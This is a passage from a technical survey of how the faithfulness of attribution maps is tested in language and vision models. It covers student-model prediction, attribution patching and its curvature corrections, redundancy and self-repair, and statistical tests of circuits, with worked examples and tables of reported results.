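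One remedy would be to change "letters" to "letter" and keep only the sentences in which the predicted verb changes too. This would confirm, without deleting anything, that the subject matters, but not that it is the only word that matters. The large differences are informative even without this check. On the smaller Llama model, AttnLRP scores 0.814 and the gradient 0.366, a gap that a few informative words besides the subject are unlikely to explain. The difference between 0.718 and 0.705 on BERT-base is much weaker evidence.

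A wrong answer key can also change the results. Arras and colleagues report that an earlier version of this test marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with that key and 0.81 with their corrected one.

### Predicting another model's output

If a map contains enough information about a model's behaviour, someone given the map should be able to predict that behaviour. Earlier studies asked people to predict a model's output with and without explanations. A second model, called the student, can replace the people. The student is a restricted decoder because it has a fixed architecture and limited training data.

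Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, applied this idea to translation into English from German, French and Arabic. The teacher was Marian-MT, a transformer with about 74 million parameters. They computed a map for each of the teacher's translations, with one score for every pair of source token and translated token. They rescaled each translated token's scores to run from 0 to 1.

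Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained a student of the same design on up to 220,000 sentence pairs per language. The student's encoder reads the source text, and its decoder writes the translation. The student received each source text with its map in both training and testing. They combined the map with the encoder's attention scores before the softmax by adding, multiplying, averaging or replacing, and multiplying usually worked best.

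The next table shows how closely the student reproduced the teacher's translations when the scores were multiplied. BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Value zeroing sets one source token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the internal representation changes. The attention map averages the teacher's attention weights over layers and heads.

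| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient × input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
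| GradientSHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

Attention and value zeroing perform best in every language, and using any of the maps gives better results than using none. Attention's strong performance appears to contradict the earlier evidence that attention weights don't reliably show what matters.

But the ranking depends on how the student receives the map. Injecting maps into cross-attention, where the decoder draws on the source text, mostly made translations worse, even though this is the natural place for scores that link source tokens to translated tokens. With human translations as the target, a French–English student scored 27.0 without a map. Multiplying its cross-attention scores by the attention map lowered this to 19.9, while the IG map raised it to 31.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that once the student departs from the expected translation, the map's columns no longer match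 the words it is generating.

The test may also favour maps that resemble attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reconstruct each map from the source text and its translation. In the experiments with human translations, this transformer's success in finding the top three source tokens correlated with the student's BLEU score across attribution methods, at about 0.88 to 0.97. They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate, but a map could be hard to imitate and still be faithful to the teacher.

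The gradient-based maps in this study also differ from their standard forms. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the length of each token's score vector, which removes the sign and breaks completeness for IG. They report that averaging the vector's entries gave worse results, but a low rank in this study does not show that a signed IG map contains less information.

### Maps that contain the answer

The student in the translation study receives a map computed for the translation it has to produce. The map has one column per translated token, so it can reveal the translation's length and which source words each part comes from. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised and use the scores only to compare methods. Even so, one map may score higher than another by revealing more about the translation rather than by better showing how the teacher produced it.

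Their results with human translations suggest that this happens. The teacher had not written those translations, yet its maps raised BLEU by up to 20.0, 28.8 and 27.9 points for the three languages, compared with 20.9, 29.6 and 23.3 for the teacher's own translations. The starting scores differ, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the maps clearly did not need to explain the teacher's own output to be useful. Random and nearly diagonal maps lowered BLEU by about 2 to 4 points, so the real maps do contain useful information, but these controls do not show whether that information is about the teacher or just the translation. Word alignments from a program with no access to the teacher would be a better control.

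*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes the same problem for systems that learn to select features and predict from the selection. If there are at least as many features as classes, the choice of a single feature can encode the class.

For example, suppose an input has two tokens, each A or B with equal probability, and a model outputs "positive" if they match and "negative" if they differ. A map selects the first token when the output is positive and the second when it is negative.

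| Text | Model's output | What the student receives |
|---|---|---|
| A A | Positive | A _ |
| B B | Positive | B _ |
| A B | Negative | _ B |
| B A | Negative | _ A |

The value of one token gives no information about the output, so a student that used only the value would be right half the time. But the student can instead use the position the map selected, and then it is always right. The map is sufficient for the output, and even equivalent to it, but it wrongly suggests that the model relied on one token. Requiring a simple decoder does not exclude this map, because the decoder needs only one rule.

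Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding through conditional dependence. In the example, the output is positive 50% of the time when the first token is A, but it becomes certain once we also know that the map selected this token. The choice of token therefore adds information about the output that the token's value does not contain. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model.

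A faithful map can also encode the prediction in its choice of words. Suppose a classifier adds 1 for "great" and subtracts 2 for "dull", and the map shows only the word that contributes most to the predicted class. It shows "great" for "great film" and "dull" for "great but dull". The classifier labels some texts containing "great" as negative, but whenever the map shows "great", the prediction is positive. The selection reveals the prediction even though it correctly identifies the largest contribution. Encoding is therefore a reason to distrust a high score on a prediction test, but it doesn't prove that the map is wrong.

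### Proposed remedies

The EVAL-X metrics replace the student with an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts. Random masks are unrelated to the answer, so the evaluator cannot learn a code based on position. In the two-token example, it would give "A _" a 50% chance of being positive, and the encoding map would score no better than chance.

A map can still highlight words that happen to fit the answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that selects words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label in the training data. With ten tokens per film review, the evaluator reached an accuracy of 83.7%, above the cutoff meant to catch encoding. The method used no information about the model except its predicted labels. If a model read only the last sentence of each review, this method could still highlight "wonderful" in the first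 sentence.

In 2022, Danish Pruthi and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, in which the student gets maps during training but not during testing. A code for the answer is then useless because the student has no map when it makes its predictions. The maps can help only if they teach the student something about which words matter in general. This method no longer tests whether an individual map determines an individual output, so it answers a somewhat different question from sufficiency.

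A test closer to the auditor's needs would have the student predict how the teacher responds to an edit chosen after the map is computed. Storing the original answer would then be much less useful, because the same edit can change the output differently for inputs that had the same output before it, as with x₁²x₂.

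## Tests that change the model's internal activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can use the gradient to predict the effect of any edit to an internal activation, without training a student model. The auditor can then make the edit and compare the result with the prediction.

### The predicted effect of an edit

Activation patching is the usual way to measure how much a component matters. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in a controlled way, such as a swapped name. They then run the first prompt again, replace one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and record the change in a score M, such as the difference between two logits. Testing every component requires a separate run for each one on each prompt, which takes a lot of compute in a model with many thousands of heads and neurons.

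Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. Let a be the component's activation and δ the edit. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of M with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

predicted effect = edit · gradient

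If the edit sets the activation to zero, then δ = −a and the predicted effect is −a · ∇M(a). This is the component's gradient × input score with the sign reversed. A gradient × input map of heads and neurons therefore gives the predicted effect of ablating each one, with the sign reversed.

The prediction is exact if M is linear between a and a + δ. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes between those points. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with attention scores of 5 and 0 and values of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.993, so the head outputs 9.93. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is 0.066.

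| New value of the first score | Real change in output | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | −0.0070 | −0.0066 |
| 4 | −0.113 | −0.066 |
| −5 | −9.87 | −0.66 |

The softmax is saturated (nearly flat) at the starting point. The gradient is accurate on the flat part but misses 93% of the effect of an edit that crosses the steep part.

### Gradients and probes on sparse features

Guo and colleagues compared the effects that gradients predicted with the effects of real edits in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each edit changed one feature of a sparse autoencoder at a single layer of the model. The score was the log-probability of the right answer on tasks such as naming a country's capital or subtracting two-digit numbers. They also predicted the effects with a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's activity at the last token. The regression's slope predicts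 how much the output will change when the feature does.

The first test steered the models by adding a small multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. The median ratio of the real effect to the gradient prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001 in all four models. The probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The near-perfect result for gradients mainly confirms that the calculation was right. It is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a derivative is by definition accurate for small enough steps.

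Larger steps are a harder test of the gradient's predictions. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still gave the correct sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, most features had a real effect that differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

Guo and colleagues then set single features to zero. The table shows how often each prediction had the same sign as the real effect, among ablations that had any effect.

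| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe scored worse than chance, but it did not necessarily reverse the sign in most cases, because a prediction of zero also counts as wrong. It predicts zero for any feature that is never active at the last token, even if the feature matters at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the features had a clear gradient prediction but a negligible probe prediction. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

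In an example that Guo and colleagues picked after seeing the overall results, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. A statistical test of importance ranked one feature first, but setting it to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised the probability to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter of the size. One backward pass predicted both results closely.

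To predict the average effect of an ablation, one should multiply the edit by the gradient on each prompt and then average the products. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3 on one prompt, and is inactive with a gradient of 0 on another. The predicted effects of ablating it are −6 and 0, which average to −3. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient would give only −1.5. Sparse features are inactive on most prompts, so this error can be larger than the product of the averages.

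Gradient predictions also helped to find influential groups of features. For every model and task, groups of up to ten features with the largest predictions had larger average effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. In three of the four models, they also did better than groups chosen by the importance test from the Turkish example. However, a group's effect can be large without equalling the sum of the predictions for its members.

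### Curvature and larger edits

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the terms that attribution patching omits. They estimate its relative error from the second-order term:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |predicted effect|)

A reliability score far below 1 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention head above, the second-order term for changing the attention score from 5 to −5 is −3.28, so the reliability score is about 4.9. This is a clear sign that the estimate may be wrong, and it is available before anyone makes the edit.

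Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimates comes from the rest of the network, not from the activation function of the neuron being patched. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave an error of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

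Their repair adds the second-order term for the whole network. A program can obtain it with a second backward pass, without constructing H. For large edits, they divide the edit into K steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. In the attention head, the results are:

| Estimate for changing the score from 5 to −5 | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.66 |
| Gradient and curvature | −3.94 |
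| Gradient and curvature, five steps | −9.94 |
| Real change | −9.87 |

The five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients (IG) would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size. On the hardest task for smaller models, the multi-step method was more accurate than IG and used less than a third of the compute.

Another repair is to measure the actual effects of a few components and use them to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on one prompt have the same sign. They measured a sample of components, took the median error, and shifted every unmeasured estimate by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used to measure the components with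 the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so corrections learned from earlier prompts can be applied to new ones without measuring anything on them. On a factual task, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

Attribution patching can also be too inaccurate to be useful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The rank correlation between the two methods' results was 0.097, which was not statistically significant. For changes to direction words, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the real effect was negative. Good agreement between the methods on one model is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on a different architecture.

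### When either of two components is enough

A gradient can correctly predict the effect of every single ablation and still be wrong about removing two components together. Suppose components A and B have activations a and b, and the output is

a + b − ab

At a = b = 1, the output is 1. If only one activation falls to 0, the output remains 1 because the other is enough. If both fall to 0, so does the output. The product ab also outputs 1 at a = b = 1, but it falls to 0 if either activation does.

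| Change or score | Either is enough: a + b − ab | Both are needed: ab |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | −1 |
| Remove B | 0 | −1 |
| Remove both | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of the two gradient predictions | 0 | −2 |
| IG from (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing either component alone, both when the components are redundant and when both are needed. The sum of the two predictions underestimates the effect of removing both components in the redundant case and overestimates it when both are needed. Integrated gradients (IG) gives the correct total effect but the same map in both cases, so an auditor could not use the map to tell whether removing component A alone would change anything.

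The missing information is in the second-order terms that involve both components. The Taylor expansion for a joint edit includes a term that multiplies ∂²M/∂a∂b by both edits. In the redundant case, this derivative is −1 and both edits are −1, so the term contributes −1, which is the whole joint effect. M has zero curvature in each component alone, so Zhang and Wang's correction for single components would not help. They note that measuring the joint terms for n components takes on the order of n² calculations.

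Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found redundancy of this kind in small transformers. Ye trained models with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye ranked each model's 20 components (16 heads and four feed-forward blocks) by gradient size and by how far accuracy fell when the component's output was fixed at its average. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Individual sorting runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Setting outputs to zero instead gave similar means of 0.73 and 0.34.

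Some early heads in the sorting models had large gradients but little effect when ablated. Ablating one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single ablations predict, but this ratio divides the effect of ablating a group by the average effect of ablating one head. Ye counted 35 such heads over the ten runs, or 3.5 per run on average. If each joint ablation removed all of these heads in a run, the single effects would add up to about 11 points, and the joint effect would be about four times as large. That is still strong evidence of redundancy, though the joint effect varied greatly between runs. Joint ablation lowered accuracy by 10 points in one run and reduced it to zero in two others.

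The low correlation for sorting does not contradict Guo and colleagues' results, because Ye's gradient scores include no term for removing a component's output. They measure the size of the loss gradient with respect to the component's weights, as some pruning methods do, which shows how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those weights. A direct test of attribution patching would multiply the gradient at each component's output by the difference between that output and its average.

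### Self-repair

In the redundant example, B contributes the same amount whether or not A is ablated. In self-repair, another part of the model changes its contribution in response to the ablation. Suppose A outputs a, which is 1 on the original run, and a later component B outputs 1 − a. The total a + (1 − a) is always 1, so ablation and the gradient both give A an effect of zero. If we freeze B at its original output of 0, removing A lowers the total from 1 to 0. Both results are correct, but the zero effect describes the model's response to losing A, while the drop from 1 to 0 describes A's contribution on the original run.

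Earlier work found two main reasons why models partly compensate for an ablation. Some later heads and feed-forward neurons suppress a signal from earlier layers and stop suppressing it when the signal weakens. Layer normalisation also rescales what remains after an ablation, which partly restores its size.

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, describe a third cause, inside attention. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of ½, ½ and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we remove the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. Only removing both scores changes the output. The derivative with respect to one score is

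weight · (value − output)

The gradient with respect to the score is ½ · (1 − 1) = 0 for each of the first two tokens. Neither ablating a single score nor taking its gradient shows that the head relies on those tokens.

Edin and colleagues tested how common this is by ablating the two largest scores in many attention patterns, separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the effect on the head's own contribution rather than the final output so that later components could not compensate.

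Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass in three ways. It treats the normalisation scale as a constant, halves the gradient at products of two quantities, and recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even. For example, attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. With values of 1, 1 and 0, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the first score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the same formula gives 0.030. This larger number makes the head's reliance on the first token visible, but it no longer describes the effect of a small change in that score.

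Edin and colleagues tested GIM by deleting input tokens cumulatively. The table gives comprehensiveness as a share of the original output on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence.

| Model | Gradient × input | IG | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
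| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GIM is far better than gradient × input on four of the five models. It is at most slightly better than AttnLRP, and clearly worse than it on the smaller Qwen model. Like GIM, AttnLRP holds the normalisation scale constant and halves gradients at products, so GIM's temperature change probably adds little to its score in this test. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature using another model's results on FEVER and one other dataset, which may slightly favour GIM. They acknowledge that they cannot show the improvement comes from handling self-repair.

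The test also suits GIM's aim because it removes several tokens together. A method meant to predict the effects of single ablations should give each redundant component a score of zero. Edin and colleagues argue that each redundant component still deserves credit if it was contributing before the ablation, just as two soldiers who each fire a fatal shot are both responsible for the death. They would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after another is ablated. This rule is reasonable for explaining the original run, but an auditor who wants to know whether disabling one head is safe needs the effect of that single ablation.

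### Relevance patching and integrated gradients on edges

Relevance patching replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the altered derivatives of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of gradient to select neurons for editing. It cites a 2025 finding by Jafari and colleagues that such gradients estimate patching effects better than ordinary ones.

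For the Swish activation, LRP replaces the slope at z with Swish(z)/z, which is the average slope between 0 and z because Swish(0) = 0. It therefore gives the exact change in the activation when z is set to zero, but it can be wrong for other edits.

| Edit to z | Real change in Swish(z) | True slope predicts | LRP predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | 0.238 | −0.182 | 0.238 |
| −2 to −1 | −0.031 | −0.091 | 0.119 |

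LRP predicts the first edit's effect exactly but gives the wrong sign for the second, so which derivative is more faithful depends on the edit. In a full transformer, errors at different operations can add up or cancel, so the only way to find out which derivative is better for a given model is to compare both with real patches.

Integrated gradients, computed along a path from the original activation to its replacement, gives the same result as activation patching, apart from numerical error, if the path changes only one component. But each component would then need its own path, which removes most of the method's speed advantage over patching.

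A version that needs less compute scores the connections, or edges, between components. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed averaging that gradient over several inputs between the two prompts, and found that the resulting circuits were more faithful than those based on a single gradient. The same few backward passes are used to score every edge, but all components now change together as the input moves from one prompt to the other. The scores therefore divide up a joint effect, like the ½ and ½ in the redundant example, and need not match the effect of cutting a single edge.

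To compare how well GIM, attribution patching and IG rank internal components, Edin and colleagues replaced the components' activations with averages, one layer at a time. On the smallest Llama model, GIM did best in early layers and IG was slightly better in middle and late ones. Other models showed similar patterns.

### SHAP scores for sparse features

Scores can also fail a causal test because they explain a different model from the one the test edits, or a different edit from the one it makes. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from sparse features in GPT-2's seventh layer. They used SHAP to explain the classifiers, then edited features in GPT-2 itself and measured how the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

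The table shows rank correlations, across 116 features, between each feature's average SHAP score and the effect of increasing that feature at the last token. It includes correlations for both the size of the effect and its signed value.

| Classifier | Size | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations with size are weak but statistically significant, while those with direction are not significant. SHAP, IG and gradient × input agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network. So agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they describe the model correctly.

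In the linear case, the average SHAP scores probably fail on direction because their signs depend partly on which texts were sampled. A feature's average score is its weight in the classifier multiplied by the difference between its mean in the 2,000 test texts and its mean in 100 reference texts. If a feature has a weight of 2 and means of 0.31 in the test texts and 0.33 in the reference texts, its score is −0.04, although increasing the feature raises the classifier's prediction. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both sets of texts at random from the same dataset, so the sign of the difference is largely due to chance. The weights themselves don't depend on this difference, and they had a correlation of 0.410 with the signed effect.

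That seems to conflict with the poor performance of Guo and colleagues' probes, but the edits differ. Xie and Al-Moubayed's edit applies only at the last token, where their classifier also reads the features. Guo and colleagues' ablations changed features at nearly every position, while their probe read them only at the last.

SHAP scores for individual texts matched the direction of ablation effects better than averaged scores did. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features that were active in a text, the text's own scores had mean correlations with the signed effect of 0.144 and 0.094 for the two classifiers. For the averaged scores, the correlations were −0.311 and −0.438. Even the correlations for individual texts are weak, and they come from one small model and one layer.

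### Important for removal or for retraining

The "importance" of a whole layer can also refer to different interventions. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured how much the loss rises when the model skips a layer and how much the layer's weights change during fine-tuning. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the layer rankings from these two measures were negatively correlated. Skipping early layers raised the loss most, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. At 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was close to zero.

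Gradient-based scores agreed better with the effect of skipping a layer, which fits the Taylor expansion. Skipping a layer subtracts its contribution from the residual stream, so the expansion predicts an effect equal to minus that contribution times the gradient there. This product does not represent how fine-tuning would proceed, so a developer choosing which layers to fine-tune could not rely on these scores to predict the effect.

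Abbes and colleagues' results may also help to explain Ye's. Skipping a layer removes all its heads at once, and Ye found that most of the heads that could be removed individually without damage, but not together, were in early layers. An early layer can therefore be necessary even when few of its heads are individually necessary. This is only a possible connection, because the models differ greatly in size and training.

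### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended attribution from single components to graphs of an entire computation. They trained a separate network to replace a language model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features. For each prompt, they froze the attention weights and normalisation scales and added correction terms for the replacement's errors. With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections, and each edge of the graph shows one contribution.

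The sum is exact because of the freezing, so its exactness is not evidence that the original model would respond to an edit as the graph suggests. The researchers tested this by changing groups of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. For instance, a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and its graph has a path through features that represent Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

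The result of this replacement is much better evidence for the path than an exact sum, because the replacement could have had no effect or an unrelated one. But the test covers a group of features and looks for a large change in the answer, so it does not establish the strength of each edge. It also does not show whether another path could produce the same answer if this one were blocked.

Freezing attention leaves out part of the model's response to an edit. A graph can show what a head copied from "Dallas", but not why the head attended to that token, or whether it would still do so after the edit. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers added a way to attribute attention scores to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. This helps explain why a head attended to a token, but the attention weights can still change nonlinearly after an edit.

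A graph with frozen attention weights may predict the effect of ordinary replacements well but miss much of the effect of a trained edit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measured the effect of replacing a model's whole internal state with one from another prompt, and 90% of that effect remained when the attention weights were frozen. But when the researchers trained an intervention to change the output by editing only selected directions, its effects outside the intended route ran largely through the attention weights. An attention weight of 0.01 becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/0.01) = 4.6. Edits found by optimisation can raise the score that much even where swapping the whole state does not.

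### The same output from a different computation

An edit that preserves the output can still change how the model produces it. Zhang and McMillan (2025) show in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* that this can give a misleading relevance map an excellent score on the insertion test. They searched for maps whose top-ranked pixels kept the predicted probability high as the rest of the image turned black. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, these maps had areas under the insertion curve of 0.729 for one convolutional network and 0.849 for another, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods.

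To see whether the network was still using the same internal features, they first found a set of channels that supported the prediction on the original image. They did this by removing channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most lowered the predicted class's probability, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels set to zero. Insertion areas fell to 79% and 82% of their original values for the optimised maps, and to between 36% and 46% for the other methods they compared. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. With the optimised maps, the network was therefore producing the right output largely through other channels.

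Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any step of the search that would push an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version reduced the insertion areas to 0.512 and 0.590, still higher than those of the existing methods. With the supporting channels removed, its maps kept only 36% and 42%, about as much as the existing methods' maps.

The evidence is weaker for transformers. On a small vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of removing channels, choosing the patches that supported the original prediction. The optimised map kept 45% of its insertion area and AttnLRP kept 47%, so this test did not distinguish the map that rerouted the computation. Two other checks did distinguish it. The optimised map's attention outputs were further from their original values, and the same search could make an all-black image produce the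 chosen class for 99.5% of targets. The strict version of the remedy lowered this rate to 0.1%.

The experiments cover only image classifiers, and ordinary gradient maps are not optimized for a high insertion score. The risk is greater when developers tune an attribution method on the same erasure metric they later report as evidence of faithfulness.

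## How formal statements about faithfulness are checked

A claim that a relevance map determines every downstream function covers infinitely many functions, so no finite number of experiments can confirm it. A single pair of inputs can refute it, if the two have the same map but the model behaves differently on them. Researchers can search for such pairs, run statistical tests of weaker claims, or try to prove a claim. Proofs can contain mistakes, so a person or a program has to check them.

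### A search for colliding maps

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a relevance map determines how a loan model's approval score responds when income rises by 0.1. The auditor could search for collisions, which are pairs of applications with nearly equal maps but clearly different responses.

1. **Set the tolerances.** For example, two maps match if no score differs by more than 0.01, and two responses differ if they are more than 0.05 apart. The auditor has to fix these numbers in advance, since adjusting them later could make collisions appear or disappear.
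2. **Choose what to sample.** This might be last year's applications, drawn at random.
3. **Find matching maps.** Most random pairs have different maps and so provide no test of sufficiency. The auditor can compute the maps for a large fixed pool of applications, match each newly drawn application to the one in the pool with the closest map, and discard it if even that map is outside the tolerance.
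4. **Compare the behaviour.** The auditor raises the income in both applications and runs the model.
5. **Recheck any collision** at higher numerical precision, in case it is a rounding error.

By the recovery lemma, the auditor can compare the model's internal states in step 4 instead of repeating the search for each downstream function. If two inputs have the same map but different states, the map is insufficient for at least one function of the state. However, the states may differ only in ways that affect no output.

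A collision within the tolerances refutes the claim that maps within 0.01 of each other imply responses within 0.05. It does not refute exact sufficiency, but that claim is nearly trivial for a finite set of prompts.

If the search finds no collisions, the auditor can put an upper limit on their rate. If at least 1% of matched pairs collided, the probability of finding none in 300 independent trials would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. After 300 trials without a collision, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/n for n trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. The trials must be independent, so the 300 pairs that can be formed from 25 applications do not count as 300 trials, because each application appears in 24 of them.

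The bound also holds only for the sampled distribution. For x₁²x₂, integrated gradients from a zero baseline give a map that depends only on the output. If every sampled input has a positive x₁ and x₂ = 1, the output determines x₁, and the search will never find a collision. If x₂ can vary, (3, 1) and (1, 9) collide because both outputs are 9. To find rare collisions, an auditor could use an optimiser that reduces the difference between two maps while increasing the difference between the responses. But if the optimiser finds no collisions, the auditor learns nothing about the collision rate, because the pairs were not a random sample.

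### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Statistical tests of this kind are most developed for circuits, subnetworks that researchers claim carry out a particular task. A circuit resembles a relevance map that gives each connection, or edge, a score of 1 or 0, and researchers sometimes choose the edges by attribution patching. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier work. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the values on all other edges with zeros or values from an altered prompt.

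Their three strictest tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against this:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. Formally, |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε, with ε = 0.1.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
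- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing a random, presumably useless edge does, in over 90% of comparisons. To get the random edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit. The circuit fails if they can reject the hypothesis for any edge, after a correction for testing many edges.

Two of the circuits were synthetic. A compiler had turned short programs into transformers, so the right circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes a date range with a later year.

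| Circuit | Model | How often the circuit outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled transformers | Always tied | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two layers, attention only | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four layers, attention only | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
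| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. Shi and colleagues report a pass in their main results, but they report in their appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were significant.

The equivalence test compares performance, so a circuit can pass without giving the same outputs as the model. Suppose the model scores 2 on every prompt, while the circuit scores 10 on half of them and −10 on the rest. The circuit passes because it outscores the model on half the prompts, even though its scores are never close to the model's. A circuit that scores 1.99 on every prompt fails because it never outscores the model. By the formula, even an exact copy would fail, since ties do not count as higher scores. For this reason, Shi and colleagues could not apply the test to the synthetic circuits and counted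 them as equivalent by design.

A circuit can also pass because there was too little data to detect a difference. If a circuit outscores the model on 2 of 10 prompts, the p-value is about 0.18 and the circuit passes. If it does so on 20 of 100, it clearly fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction data contained only 40 text sequences, so the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is fairly weak evidence.

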